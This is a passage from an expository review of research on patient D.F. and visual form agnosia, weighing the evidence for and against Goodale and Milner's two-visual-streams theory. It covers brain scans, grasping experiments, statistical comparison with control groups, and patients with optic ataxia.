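They also make the stronger claim that the visual processing that controls a healthy person's movements is unconscious too, and that the common-sense belief that conscious vision controls our actions is an illusion. D.F.'s case supports this less directly than it supports the division into two streams. A healthy person who posts a card also sees the slot, and D.F. shows only that a person can post the card without that experience. To conclude that the experience normally plays no part in controlling the hand, one has to assume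 that her brain works like everybody else's except for the part she lost. Neuropsychologists usually make this assumption, but it is less secure for a person who has spent years getting by without seeing shapes.

### Scanning D.F.'s brain

For its first decade, the theory rested mostly on how D.F. behaved. Goodale and Humphrey warned that any link between her behaviour and the two streams was tentative, because lack of oxygen causes more diffuse damage than a stroke or a tumour. Early scans showed particularly dense damage in the ventral stream on both sides, but could not show which areas still worked.

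Tom James, Jody Culham and others, working with Goodale and Milner, scanned D.F. with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood flow as parts of the brain become more active. They reported the results in *Ventral occipital lesions impair object recognition but not object-directed grasping* (2003). In healthy people, the lateral occipital area, on the side of the occipital lobe, responds more to line drawings of objects than to scrambled versions of them. D.F.'s scans showed no such difference. A detailed anatomical scan showed that the damage on each side of her brain lay where this area is in healthy people, which explained the result.

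She can identify objects more often in coloured or greyscale pictures, and these did produce some activity in her ventral stream. The activity was more widely spread than in healthy people and did not include the lateral occipital area. This fits what she can see, because the surviving parts of her ventral stream seem to support her use of colour and texture, and the missing area is the one that distinguishes an object's shape from a jumble of lines.

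The scanner also recorded her brain activity while she grasped objects or only reached towards them. One area near the front of the dorsal stream, in a fold called the intraparietal sulcus, was more active when she grasped. Healthy people showed the same difference. Both actions involve moving the arm, so the difference should mainly reflect shaping the hand.

The evidence about the ventral stream is more convincing than the evidence about the dorsal stream, because D.F.'s missing tissue, missing response and missing ability all concern shape. The dorsal result shows that an area associated with grasping was active when D.F. grasped, but not that this area supplied information about the object's width. Experiments on healthy people help to fill this gap. Milner cites one in which magnetic pulses over the grasping area impaired immediate grasps, while pulses over the lateral occipital area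 did not. Researchers have also injected a drug into the corresponding region in monkeys, and the animals were temporarily unable to shape their hands properly.

The scans also showed considerable atrophy in parts of D.F.'s parietal lobes, so her dorsal stream was not intact. Schenk and Hesse (2017), who did not belong to the team that first studied her, say that the later scan supports the theory "with some reservations". Damage to the dorsal stream should affect at least some of her actions, so it matters whether they really are normal.

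### Twenty new controls

In the 1990s, D.F.'s investigators wrote that she posted cards and scaled her grip as well as healthy people did. However, they published her posting angles alongside those of only one control subject. A single control is not enough to measure how much healthy people vary, so the comparison cannot establish whether a patient's slightly larger errors are unusual.

To supply the missing comparison, Himmelbach, Boehme and Karnath (2012), in *20 years later*, tested 20 healthy people of D.F.'s age on posting the card, picking up Efron blocks and picking up the pebble-like shapes. They compared the results with the data that Goodale, Milner and others published on D.F. in 1991 and 1994.

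A comparison of this kind needs its own statistical test. The simplest approach would be to count how many standard deviations the patient is from the controls' average. But 20 people give only an estimate of how healthy people in general perform, and a smaller group gives a worse one. John Crawford and colleagues therefore recommend a modified *t*-test that takes the size of the control group into account:

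*t* = (*x* − *M*) / (*s* × √((*n* + 1)/*n*))

Here *x* is the patient's score, *M* is the controls' average, *s* is their standard deviation and *n* is the number of controls. The *t* statistic has *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which determine how large it must be to count as significant.

In an invented example, 20 controls post a card with an average error of 4 degrees and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a patient's average error is 7.5 degrees. The square root of 21/20 is 1.025, so *t* is the difference of 3.5 divided by 1.5 × 1.025, or 2.28. With 19 degrees of freedom, the threshold for significance at the usual 5 percent level is 2.09, so the patient is impaired. We would expect only about 2 percent of healthy people to make errors as large as hers.

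With five controls instead of 20, and the same average and standard deviation, *t* falls to 2.13 and the threshold rises to 2.78, so the patient would pass as normal. Small control groups make it easy to describe a patient's better task as spared, which is what people wanted to claim about D.F.

If both tasks use the same units, the formula also works for the difference between them. The table continues the invented example.

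| Invented errors, in degrees | Controls' average | Controls' standard deviation | Patient | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting | 4 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.28 |
| Matching | 6 | 2 | 40 | 16.6 |
| Matching minus posting | 2 | 2 | 32.5 | 14.9 |

This imaginary patient has a strong dissociation rather than a classical one, because she is impaired on both tasks but the gap between her scores is far larger than one would expect in a healthy person.

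D.F.'s real results followed the same pattern. According to Whitwell and colleagues, who include Goodale and Milner, her posting was slightly but significantly worse than that of the new controls. She also placed her fingers less well on the pebble-like shapes, but her grip on the blocks was within the controls' range. On all three tasks, she did much better when she acted than when she made the corresponding judgement, and this difference was much larger for her than for the controls.

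Whitwell and colleagues then examined her grip on Efron blocks across several studies and found that it was significantly impaired. The two results are compatible because they come from different measures. Himmelbach and colleagues used the correlation between grip and width, which reflects how consistently the hand follows the block. Whitwell and colleagues used the slope, which reflects how much more the hand opens for each extra centimetre. A person whose hand always opened by half the usual amount would have a perfect correlation but a shallow slope. D.F.'s grip seems to widen reliably with the block, but not quite enough. When she estimated width with her finger and thumb, the slope was essentially zero across studies.

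The posting result needs some caution, because D.F.'s data were about 20 years old when Himmelbach and colleagues tested their controls. A small difference in apparatus or measurement between the two laboratories could make her seem slightly impaired at posting, but it could not produce the gap between her posting and her matching.

A single damaged visual system is unlikely to explain the gap in D.F.'s case. Its weak signal about the slot would have to be good enough for posting but not for matching. But D.F. posts the card nearly as well as a healthy person, so the same signal should also have helped her match it at least a little, and there was hardly any sign that it did. Matching isn't difficult enough to hide the signal, since healthy people do it easily.

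The same statistics can help show whether D.F. fails to perceive size or only fails to report it. When two objects weigh the same, most people judge the smaller one to be heavier. This size-weight illusion tests perceived size indirectly, because people report only the weight. *The size-weight illusion in visual form agnosic patient DF* compares her with 28 people of similar age. When she could judge size only by sight, her illusion was significantly smaller than theirs, as one would expect if she did not see the difference in size. But she was only 1.7 standard deviations below their average. By the formula above, *t* is about −1.67 with 27 degrees of freedom, which is borderline even in a one-sided test for a smaller illusion. The result is consistent with her failures at matching and estimating, but it adds little evidence.

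The slight impairments mainly weaken the claim that D.F.'s dorsal stream is normal, which the scans had already made doubtful. They do not explain why she can put the card through the slot but cannot turn it to match the slot's angle when she keeps her arm still.

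## Changes to the task that remove or restore D.F.'s grasp

Small changes to a task can remove D.F.'s skill. Her hand opens to fit a block in front of her. But if an experimenter takes the block away and asks her two seconds later to show how she would have picked it up, the opening is unrelated to the block's width. Researchers have used changes like this to work out what guides her hand, and they disagree about how much she relies on touch as well as sight.

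### Two seconds later

In *Differences in the visual control of pantomimed and natural grasping movements*, Goodale, Jakobson and Keillor (1994) tested D.F. and ten healthy women on three blocks of equal area, 2.5, 3.5 and 5 centimetres wide. Each woman looked at a block for five seconds, closed her eyes, and opened them about two seconds later when she heard a tone. In some sets of trials the block was still there and she picked it up. In others the experimenter had removed it and she pretended to pick it up.

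D.F.'s grips for the narrowest and widest blocks hardly overlapped when the block was still there, but overlapped completely once it was gone. The healthy women's grips still varied with the width of the missing block, even after 30 seconds, although they moved more slowly and opened their hands less than they did for a block that was present. D.F. still reached to roughly the right place, but that was easier to remember because the places were 10 to 20 centimetres apart, while the widths differed by 2.5 centimetres at most.

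Goodale and colleagues explain the result by arguing that the dorsal stream has little or no memory. It computes each movement from current visual input, because a stored plan would be useless as soon as the person or the object moved. To act on an object that is no longer there, people have to remember what it looked like. D.F. could not remember how wide the block looked because she had never perceived its width.

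D.F. can mime a grasp when she already knows how big the object is, so her trouble after the delay was probably that she didn't know the block's width, not that she was bad at pretending. The experimenters asked her to imagine a pencil, a hazelnut, a table tennis ball, a tangerine, a tennis ball and a grapefruit, and to pretend to pick up each one. Her grip widened with the size of the imagined object, with a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.98 when she picked up the real objects.

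The experimenters also asked D.F. to look at a block and pretend to pick up an identical one 7.5 centimetres to its right. Her grips varied much more than when she picked up the block itself. The experimenters counted this as another failure, but that interpretation later turned out to be doubtful.

### The edges that guide her hand

D.F.'s hand movements also depend on the kind of pattern she is looking at. The experiment with the T-shaped slot, which she managed only half the time, was reported in Goodale, Jakobson and colleagues, *The nature and limits of orientation and pattern processing supporting visuomotor control*. In a second experiment, she had to place the front edge of a card on a rectangle that lay at various angles on a flat surface. She mainly used edges where light areas met dark ones to guide her hand. She made little use of outlines that people see only by grouping separate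 marks, such as marks that line up or look alike. Goodale and colleagues suggest that the dorsal stream may normally get this kind of information from the ventral stream. So even in their theory, healthy people may need both streams for the full range of grasps.

D.F. also needs both eyes to scale her grip well. Marotta, Behrmann and Goodale (1997), in *The removal of binocular cues disrupts the calibration of grasping*, found that patients with visual form agnosia scale their grip less well without binocular cues. D.F. also has trouble with objects at the edge of her vision, which Whitwell and colleagues link to the damage in her dorsal stream.

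### A cylinder behind a mirror

D.F. touches a block when she picks it up, but usually has no chance to touch it when she estimates its width. Schenk (2012) argued in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF* that this difference could explain why she is so much better at grasping.

To separate touch from sight, he used a mirror. People saw the reflection of a cylinder, which appeared to stand behind the mirror, and they reached behind the mirror to grasp it. Schenk could put a real cylinder there or leave the space empty without changing what they saw. The cylinders had three different diameters, and D.F. and healthy controls grasped them in four conditions:

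- A matching cylinder stood where the reflection appeared. D.F.'s grip scaling was normal.
- Nothing stood there, so her fingers closed on air. Her grip scaling disappeared.
- A matching cylinder stood there on some trials, in random order. Her grip scaling looked much the same whether or not there was anything to touch.
- The real cylinder stood in a different place from the reflection, and she had to reach for it there. She felt the correct width afterwards but did not scale her grip.

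D.F. cannot have learned the width directly from touch, since her hand opens before it reaches the cylinder, and the cylinder she had felt on the previous trial was often a different size. Schenk proposed that she can see roughly where the edges are in relation to her hand, and that she feels how far off her fingers were each time they land, so she can correct later reaches. On this account she still uses sight, but her dorsal stream does not need its own accurate measure of the object's size.

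This fits an earlier finding in *An allocentric rather than perceptual deficit in patient D.F* (Schenk, 2006) that D.F. did well on both perceptual and action tasks when the spatial information she needed was relative to her hand, but badly on both when it was relative to an object. If that is right, she has lost the ability to code positions relative to objects, and the division between perceiving and acting is less important than Goodale and Milner think.

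### Is grasping at nothing a mime?

Milner, Ganel and Goodale (2012), in *Does grasping in patient D.F. depend on vision?*, replied that Schenk's results are consistent with their theory. In their view, closing one's fingers on air is miming a grasp. People have to base a mime on the width they perceive, and D.F. does not perceive it.

The healthy controls' results support this. When people show an object's width with finger and thumb, the slope relating the opening to the width is usually steeper than when they grasp the object. With nothing behind the mirror, the controls' slopes became steeper too, as if they were estimating. Whitwell and Buckingham (2013), in *Reframing the action and perception dissociation in DF*, also found problems with the condition in which touch was available on only some trials. D.F.'s grip scaling seemed to recover relative to the controls', but the controls'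 slopes had apparently fallen, which could have produced much of the apparent recovery.

Schenk's explanation and the mime explanation seem to predict different results when touch carries no information about the visible object's width. In *DF's Visual Brain in Action*, Whitwell, Milner and colleagues used a similar mirror but, in one condition, always put the same 4.8-centimetre cylinder behind it. The reflected cylinder was 3.5, 4.8 or 6 centimetres wide, and they did not tell the participants about the mismatch. D.F.'s grip scaling should have collapsed if she needed accurate touch, but not if she only needed to touch something.

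| Slope relating hand opening to visible width | D.F. | Average of 24 healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cylinder in direct view | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Grasping behind the mirror, matching cylinder | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Grasping behind the mirror, always 4.8 cm | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Estimating a cylinder's width | 0.65 | 1.03 |
| Grasping a block of equal area | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Estimating the width of such a block | 0.06 | 0.95 |

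D.F.'s grip scaling survived the misleading touch, which flattened her slope about as much as it did the healthy people's. Her slope was not significantly below theirs, but the healthy people differed so much from one another that, by Crawford's formula, she would have counted as impaired only with a slope below about 0.09. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that her grip scaling was normal than that it survived.

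Schenk and Hesse, in *Do we have distinct systems for immediate and delayed actions?*, reply that Schenk's explanation predicts the same result. Everybody learns to rely less on what they see when the cylinder always feels the same, so D.F. and the healthy people should both show flatter slopes. But if D.F. responds to misleading touch just as healthy people do, it is hard to argue that she depends on touch more than they do. Schenk could also say that she was still benefiting from earlier accurate touch, since this condition came straight after 28 grasps of matching cylinders. But the benefit would have to last through 27 more grasps, most of them with misleading touch, and yet disappear when her fingers touched nothing.

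Their other, more serious objection is that the wider cylinders were also bigger overall, and D.F. can see some differences in overall size. Her slope for estimating the cylinders was steeper than any of her slopes for grasping them, so her success with the mirror may not have depended on her dorsal stream. The comparison is not quite fair, because healthy people's slopes are also steeper for estimating than for grasping, and D.F.'s estimates were clearly worse than theirs. But the cylinders were a poor choice for testing someone who cannot see shape. A later experiment in *DF's Visual Brain in Action II* weakens the objection considerably. Whitwell and Milner used blocks and again found that D.F.'s grip followed the visible width while her fingers always met the same width.

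Whitwell and colleagues also let D.F. pick up each equal-area block straight after estimating its width. Her slope over 30 trials was only 0.08, although her estimates should have improved if touch were all they lacked. This rules out a simple version of Schenk's explanation, but not his more precise one, in which touch corrects where the fingers land, because her fingers were not near the block when she made the estimate.

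### Touching the table

The experiment in which D.F. mimed beside a visible block became important to this dispute. The blocks were only 1 centimetre high, so her fingers would have touched the table at the end of each mime. The original experimenters had not compared her grip scaling directly with anyone else's, because the healthy women had used fewer blocks and more positions. Whitwell, Ganel and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia*, gave eight new controls exactly the task that D.F. had done, and her slope was normal compared with theirs.

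A table feels the same whatever the width of the block beside it, so D.F. did not need accurate touch to scale her grip on those trials. Her fingers would also have touched the table in the delayed mime, but there her grip no longer scaled with the block's width. The touch was of the same kind in both, but she could see the block only in the mime without the delay. Not touching the block therefore cannot by itself explain why she failed after the delay.

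This result also counts against part of Whitwell and colleagues' explanation for D.F.'s failure with the displaced cylinder. They suggested that reaching towards a place that looks empty does not engage the dorsal stream properly, but D.F. also reached towards a place that looked empty when she mimed beside the block, and her grip scaling was normal. Their other suggestion, that her fingers met the displaced cylinder at an unexpected moment, fits both results better, since she could see where the table was.

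In a second experiment, healthy people reached for reflections with or without something to touch. When there was nothing to touch, they started later, moved more slowly and opened their hands less, and their slopes became steeper. The same changes appeared when the experimenters explicitly asked them to mime. This is good evidence that people who grasp at nothing are miming, but it does not show which visual stream they use. MacNeil and Enns (2024), in *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions*, describe an emerging view that both streams contribute. They cite an experiment with professional magicians, whose mimed grasps opened as wide as real ones when they mimed beside a real object, but not when they mimed from memory. Mimed grasps evidently differ a good deal, so calling D.F.'s empty grasp a mime only partly explains it.

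### Posting a card from memory

In the original delay experiment, D.F. had to act from memory and also pretend. Hesse and Schenk (2014), in *Delayed action does not always require the ventral stream*, removed the pretence by having her post a card through a real slot. She and ten healthy women of similar age looked at the slot for a second and a half through goggles that could turn cloudy. In the hardest condition, the goggles then clouded over, and when a tone sounded three seconds later, the women posted the card without seeing the slot or their hands. The experimenters measured the card's angle 2 centimetres before it reached the slot.

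D.F. got the card through every time, and her errors were no larger than those of the healthy women. But, as in 1991, she did badly when she had to match the card to a visible slot without posting it. If acting after a delay and miming both required the ventral stream, she should have failed at both.

Hesse and Schenk tested whether D.F. was relying on touch by replacing the slot with a white bar on a computer screen. The card always hit the screen, so she could not feel whether its angle was right. After three seconds with the goggles clouded, she was still as accurate as the healthy women.

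The experimenters then removed only the bar and left everything else in view. The healthy women became more accurate, but D.F. did not. After three seconds, her average error was about 10 degrees, while theirs was less than 6. Hesse and Schenk think the healthy women used the surroundings as landmarks, for example by remembering the bar's angle relative to the edge of the screen. D.F. is poor at judging how things are placed relative to one another, so landmarks would not help her much. This could also explain why she did worse than healthy people in earlier experiments on delayed pointing and eye movements, where the surroundings stayed visible. However, clouding the goggles had also hidden the women's hands, so the healthy women may instead have improved because they could now see their hands.

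D.F. knew in advance which trials would include a delay, so she may have prepared for it. She could, for example, have thought "two o'clock" when she saw the slot and remembered the phrase. Hesse and Schenk point out that her dorsal stream would then have had to supply the right words for an angle, which it cannot do according to Goodale and Milner's theory. More simply, she may have got ready to turn her wrist while she could see the slot and stayed ready until the tone. Even then, she would have kept an angle in mind, or at least in her motor system, for three seconds without an intact ventral stream. To rule out preparation, the experimenters would have to mix immediate and delayed trials unpredictably.

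Recordings from monkeys, cited by Schenk and Hesse, also suggest that the dorsal stream can hold information for a while. Dorsal neurons stayed active for several seconds while the animals remembered a target. Some evidence from healthy people weighs against this, because magnetic pulses over the lateral occipital area affected delayed grasps but don't impair immediate ones. However, the pulses changed how fast the hand opened, not how wide, so it isn't clear that they disrupted memory for the object's size.

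### What the changes rule out

The table lists the main conditions. "Sight" means what D.F. could see when she began to move, and "touch" means what her fingers or the card touched at the end of the movement.

| Task | Sight | Touch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | block | block | grip scaled |
| Mime picking up a block removed 2 seconds earlier | empty table | table | no scaling |
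| Mime beside a block | block | table | grip scaled |
| Grasp a reflection, matching cylinder | reflection | correct width | grip scaled |
| Grasp a reflection, same cylinder every time | reflection | constant width | grip scaled |
| Grasp a reflection, nothing there | reflection | nothing | no scaling |
| Reach for a cylinder away from its reflection | reflection | correct width, other place | no scaling |
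| Post a card after 3 seconds | nothing | slot | normal |
| Aim a card at a remembered bar | nothing | screen | normal |
| Aim a card at a remembered bar | surroundings and hand | screen | impaired |
| Turn a card beside a slot | slot | no slot | severely impaired |

Schenk established that seeing an object is not enough for D.F. to grasp it normally. Goodale, Milner and their colleagues had not predicted this, and they changed their theory to say that the dorsal stream controls a grasp properly only if the hand touches something at the end. The amendment is reasonable and correctly predicted that D.F. would cope with a cylinder of constant width. But nobody has explained in detail why a touch at the end of one reach should affect how the hand opens on the next.

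Goodale and Milner's side has shown that the touch does not have to be accurate. Schenk's title, which denies that D.F. has any dissociation without touch, is therefore too strong. He and Hesse have since written that he never meant touch to explain all of her successes, noting that she can avoid obstacles and point at targets without informative touch. In their view, touch is one of several cues that help her compensate for poor vision. Healthy people who lose one cue can switch to another, but D.F. has few others to use.

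Hesse and Schenk have the better case on memory. One clear success after a delay refutes the rule that delayed actions always need the ventral stream, unless D.F. was using an unidentified trick. That success does not show that the rule is wrong for grasping. An experimenter could test this by showing her a block, covering her eyes for a few seconds, and then having her pick up the real block without seeing it.

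### When D.F. passes tests of perception

D.F. can also do better on tests of perception than her perception alone would allow. If her hand opens to fit a block, she can learn something about the block from that movement. In 1996 Kelly Murphy and colleagues reported that she used cues from her own movements as a strategy for making perceptual judgements.

In *Concurrent visuomotor behaviour improves form discrimination*, Schenk and Milner found that D.F. told shapes apart more accurately while she was reaching to grasp them. Control experiments suggested that she was not simply feeling how far her fingers had opened. The improvement disappeared when the different shapes had the same width, so she seems to have gained some access to the width her brain had computed for the grasp, but not to the shape itself. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the two-stream theory, in which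 information in the dorsal stream guides movements but never reaches a person's judgements.

Imagining a movement may be enough. In 1997 Chris Dijkerman and David Milner reported that D.F. did better on a perceptual task when they told her to imagine making a movement. An experimenter who wants to measure what she sees therefore has to control her hand movements and, as far as possible, the ones she imagines. But she does not always use these strategies. She still could not match the angle of the slot when Hesse and Schenk tested her, after she had taken part in experiments for about 20 years.

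## Patients with the reverse problem and the dispute over two visual streams

D.F. can post a card through a slot but cannot turn the card to match the slot's angle when she is not posting it. People with optic ataxia have the reverse problem. After damage to the parietal lobe, their visually guided reaching or grasping is inaccurate, though they can often still describe the target. When some of them reach for a slot, their hand goes to the wrong place and their wrist does not turn to the right angle, yet they seem able to show the angle by turning their wrist without reaching. Goodale and Milner attribute optic ataxia to dorsal stream damage and treat it as the other half of a double dissociation with D.F.

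### Bálint's patient and later cases

The Hungarian physician Rezső Bálint named the condition in 1909. His patient missed objects when he reached for them with his right hand, but not with his left, so he could see where things were. His right hand could still find parts of his own body, so it was not simply weak or clumsy. He could also notice only one object at a time and had trouble shifting his gaze, which made it hard to tell whether the misreaching was a separate problem. In 1967 Raymond Garcin and colleagues described the misreaching without these other symptoms.

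In 1988 Marie-Thérèse Perenin and Alain Vighetto reported on ten patients with damage on one side of the brain. According to *Rise and fall of the two visual systems theory* (Rossetti, Pisella and McIntosh, 2017), these patients made most of their errors when the target was in the half of the visual field opposite the damage. Patients with optic ataxia also have trouble grasping. They open their hand very wide, presumably to avoid missing the object, and fit their fingers to it only after touching it.

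### R.V. and the smooth shapes

The experiment in which D.F. picked up pebble-like shapes so well also included a patient with optic ataxia. *Separate neural pathways for the visual analysis of object shape* (Goodale, Meenan and colleagues, 1994) compared D.F. with this patient, R.V., a 55-year-old woman whose strokes had damaged both sides of her brain where the occipital and parietal lobes meet. On a test of 20 line drawings, R.V. named all of them and D.F. named two.

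The experimenters cut twelve shapes from wood 6 millimetres thick and painted them white. In the perceptual test, they put two shapes side by side and asked whether they were the same or different. R.V. was right 90 percent of the time when matching shapes faced the same way and 80 percent when one was rotated. D.F. could not do either version.

For the grasping test, the women wore thimbles inked in two colours, which marked where the thumb and index finger first touched each shape. The experimenters drew a line between the two marks and measured how far it passed from the shape's centre of mass. D.F.'s lines passed about as close to the centre as a healthy woman's, but R.V.'s passed significantly further away, and she often had to steady her grip after touching the shape.

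R.V. did better than D.F. at telling the shapes apart, and D.F. did better than R.V. at grasping them, so the result passes Shallice's test. The comparison is also unusually direct, because both tasks used the same objects. But R.V. still made mistakes in the perceptual test, about 6 in 56 trials with matching orientations and 11 in 56 with rotated shapes, whereas the only control, a healthy woman, made none. The larger control group that Himmelbach and colleagues tested later placed their fingers slightly better than D.F. had. R.V.'s damage also extended into the primary visual cortex on the left. These problems make it doubtful that either woman was normal at her better task, but they do not explain why the two had opposite results.

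### Better after a delay

D.F.'s grip scaling disappears when she mimes picking up a block she saw two seconds earlier, but a delay helps some patients with optic ataxia. Milner, Dijkerman and colleagues tested I.G., a woman with parietal damage on both sides (*Grasping the past*, 2001). She could not open her hand to fit objects of different sizes when she reached for them immediately. When the experimenters removed an object and asked her to mime picking it up, her grip did fit its size.

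With practice, I.G. also learned to fit her grip to a real object that she had seen a few seconds before. On some trials the experimenters secretly swapped the object during the delay, and her hand opened to fit the one she had seen earlier. She was evidently using a memory, which on Goodale and Milner's account came from her ventral stream. Another patient, M.H., has trouble allowing for obstacles when he reaches. *Delay abolishes the obstacle avoidance deficit in unilateral optic ataxia* (2008) reports that a delay before reaching removed this problem too.

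Healthy people usually grasp less well from memory, so an easier task cannot explain why I.G. improved after a delay. Differences in difficulty are therefore unlikely to explain the contrast with D.F. The evidence from D.F. is weaker, though, because she can post a card after three seconds without seeing the slot.

### Looking at the target and looking away

Pisella and colleagues argued in *No double-dissociation between optic ataxia and visual agnosia* (2006) that the existing data did not establish a double dissociation, partly because researchers had tested the two conditions in different parts of the visual field. People with optic ataxia make errors mainly when they reach for something they are not looking at. Those with damage to only one side of the brain manage well in daily life, and one of Rossetti and colleagues' patients became a taxi driver after his stroke. But the evidence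 that people with optic ataxia perceive normally came mostly from objects they looked at directly, as did the evidence that D.F. acts normally.

Rossetti and colleagues also criticise how Milner and Goodale presented the older evidence. In their 1995 book, Milner and Goodale reproduced a figure of Perenin and Vighetto's reaching errors without its central panel. That panel showed that the patients, apart from one with several other impairments, made hardly any errors in the middle of the visual field.

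When researchers did test perception away from the centre of gaze, they found deficits there too. In 2011 Robert McIntosh and colleagues had I.G. keep her eyes still while a target jumped. In one task she pointed at the target, and in the other she pressed a button to report the jump. Her performance on the two tasks was closely related across the jumps, which suggests a common cause. She may have been slow to direct her attention to her peripheral vision, for example, in which case her misreaching would not be purely a problem of action.

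The objection has less force against the experiment with R.V., who could look freely at the shapes in both tasks. Some shapes were 20 centimetres to one side, so she may have started reaching before she looked straight at them, but the same applies to D.F. R.V. and I.G. also had damage on both sides of the brain, which can disturb actions in central vision too. The case for a double dissociation is therefore stronger for these two women than for optic ataxia in general.

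### D.F. misreaches

Himmelbach and Karnath (2007) described visual form agnosia as a disorder without deficits of action control. Five years later, Constanze Hesse, Keira Ball and Thomas Schenk found that D.F. did have such deficits. When she reached with her right hand for objects she was not looking at, she pointed inaccurately and did not scale her grip properly.

Damage to both parietal lobes should affect both hands and both sides of space. Hesse, Ball and Schenk tested this next in *Pointing in Visual Periphery* (2014). D.F. and nine healthy women pointed at dots on a touch screen that were 6.2, 12.3 or 18.4 degrees (about 5, 11 or 17 centimetres) from a central cross. When D.F. could look at the dots, she was as accurate as the healthy women except with her right hand at the furthest dots on the right, where part of her visual field is missing. When she had to keep her eyes on the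 cross, she pointed too close to it, and her errors grew with distance. At the two larger distances, she was significantly worse than the healthy women with either hand and on either side.

Rossit, Harvey and colleagues found the same pattern in tests from 2010, reported in *Impaired peripheral reaching and on-line corrections in patient DF*. They also gave D.F. another test on which patients with optic ataxia do badly. As her finger left the start button, the target sometimes jumped 6.5 centimetres to one side. Healthy people bend their reach towards the new position almost at once, and can do so without noticing the jump. D.F. often completed her reach to the old position and then made a second movement to the new one.

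| Measure | D.F. | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pointing error when not allowed to look at the target | 3.6 degrees | 0.1 degrees |
| Time to reach a still target, eyes fixed | 810 ms | 463 ms |
| Time to reach a still target, eyes free | 602 ms | 462 ms |
| When corrections appeared after a jump, eyes fixed | none within 400 ms | most within 250 to 300 ms |
| Left and right jumps eventually corrected, eyes fixed | 79 and 82 percent | 86 and 92 percent |

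D.F. moves slowly in general, which could delay her corrections. But her corrections were still significantly late in three of four comparisons after the analysis allowed for this. Letting her move her eyes helped her correct every jump, though still later than other people.

D.F. was less impaired than I.G. in one respect. When told to stop reaching if the target jumps, healthy people often swerve towards its new position before they manage to stop. D.F. also swerved, but later than healthy people do, while I.G. did not swerve at all. D.F. could stop about as quickly as healthy people, so her late swerving was not simply due to slowness in responding to the jump.

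### Can D.F. still be the model case?

Brain scans suggest why D.F. misreaches. A 2013 study found that her cortex was thinner than normal on both sides of the brain, in the grooves within the parietal lobe and between the parietal and occipital lobes. In the earlier scans by James and colleagues, reaching produced no significant activity in the upper part of the region where these lobes meet, an area commonly damaged in optic ataxia. Grasping did produce activity, which they took as a sign of a working dorsal stream. But this activity was mainly in her right hemisphere, even though she used her right hand, which normally produces more activity on the left.

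Researchers disagree about how long D.F. has had this damage. Whitwell and colleagues say that the first scans showed a parietal lesion only on the left and that the damage has since grown. Rossit and colleagues point out that the first report on her, from 1991, already mentioned damage on both sides. In 1999 David Milner and others reported that she could point normally to peripheral targets, but they compared her with only three people and did not say how they controlled where she looked. The misreaching may therefore have been present when she did the classic experiments.

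Rossit and colleagues conclude that D.F. can no longer serve as the single-case model for the two streams. They leave open the possibility that visual form agnosia and optic ataxia are dissociable, but say researchers would need purer cases to test it. Hesse and colleagues go further, arguing that an intact dorsal stream cannot explain D.F.'s successful actions because her dorsal stream is damaged. They suggest that the direction of her gaze may guide her hand. Gaze could help her find a target, but it does not specify how wide to open her fingers or which way to turn her wrist.

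Whitwell, Milner and Goodale accept that parietal damage causes D.F.'s misreaching, but say it is in the wrong place to affect her grasp much. They cite a study of 16 patients with optic ataxia, whose damage overlapped most at the junction of the parietal and occipital lobes and in the neighbouring precuneus. The area active when D.F. grasped is further forward. They also suggest her poor grip at the edge of vision results from her poor reaching, as seems to be the case with M.H. He fails to scale his grip to peripheral objects when he has to reach for them, but scales it normally when they are close enough to pick up without reaching.

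Tzvi Ganel and Goodale made the most direct reply to the critics in *Still holding after all these years* (2019). They argue that D.F.'s performance and the location of her lesions still show a clear double dissociation with optic ataxia.

They are right about the evidence on shape. D.F.'s extra parietal damage makes her success with blocks and slots more surprising. But the damage does affect how researchers can interpret her failures. With a healthy dorsal stream, for example, she might have managed the T-shaped slot without help from the ventral stream.

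### Other people who cannot see shape

*The anatomy of object recognition* (2009) describes J.S., who, like D.F., could use shape and orientation to guide the hand but had great difficulty perceiving them. Almost all the earlier patients with visual form agnosia had inhaled a poisonous gas, usually carbon monoxide. J.S. developed the condition after a stroke, which causes more limited damage. This suggests that D.F.'s dissociation is not due to her unusual pattern of damage.

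The case of J.S. is probably the best independent evidence for the dissociation. But J.S.'s damage was closer to the middle of the brain than D.F.'s, so visual form agnosia can also result from damage outside the lateral occipital area that D.F. has lost. The middle region may supply the lateral area with information about shape, in which case damage to either would have much the same effect.

Another patient, S.B., helps separate the effects of D.F.'s agnosia from those of her optic ataxia. He has large lesions on both sides of the brain and was slower than healthy people on a task that required perception, but not when he reached directly for a target. D.F. was slow on both tasks. Visual form agnosia therefore does not necessarily slow reaching, and D.F.'s slow reaching probably comes from her other damage.

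Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex can also grasp objects in the part of their visual field where they are blind. Whitwell and colleagues describe a young woman who scaled her grip to the width of objects she could not perceive. They suggest that pathways from the midbrain bypass the primary visual cortex and carry visual information to the parietal lobe. According to Rossetti and colleagues, results vary far more among such patients than among those with visual agnosia, perhaps because damage to the primary visual cortex often interrupts connections to the parietal lobe.

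The evidence from a more recent patient, A.C., is mixed. A.C. was a 29-year-old student when his heart stopped in 2010, and doctors took about 45 minutes to resuscitate him. In *Differential affection of the visual information sub-streams*, Lederer, Fimm and colleagues (2025) report that he could no longer recognise most things by their shape, but could shop, cook, catch a ball and ride a bicycle in safe places. He relied on colour, texture and small details to identify objects. For example, he recognised a lemon by its colour and surface, but mistook an apple painted black for a ball with a stem.

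The experimenters had A.C. and 11 healthy men pick up 52 everyday objects, half of them painted matt black. The participants grasped the object before naming it in half of the trials and named it first in the other half. A.C. named all 26 objects in their natural colours but only 4 of the 26 black ones. His movements took 1,979 milliseconds on average, against 906 for the healthy men.

Lederer and colleagues measured his grip by dividing the widest opening of his hand by the opening when his fingers touched the object. This ratio was normal in three of the four conditions but too large when he grasped black objects immediately. The researchers think his damaged ventral stream could not contribute enough in the time available, and that he opened his hand wider to be safe.

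A.C.'s pattern differs somewhat from D.F.'s. If his dorsal stream could measure an object's size by itself, painting the object black should have made little difference to an immediate grasp. He might have fitted his hand to the coloured objects because he recognised them and knew how big such things are, which D.F. cannot do with a plain block. But his grip was normal for the black objects when he had to try to name them first, even though he usually failed to name them. The extra time he spent looking at them may have helped.

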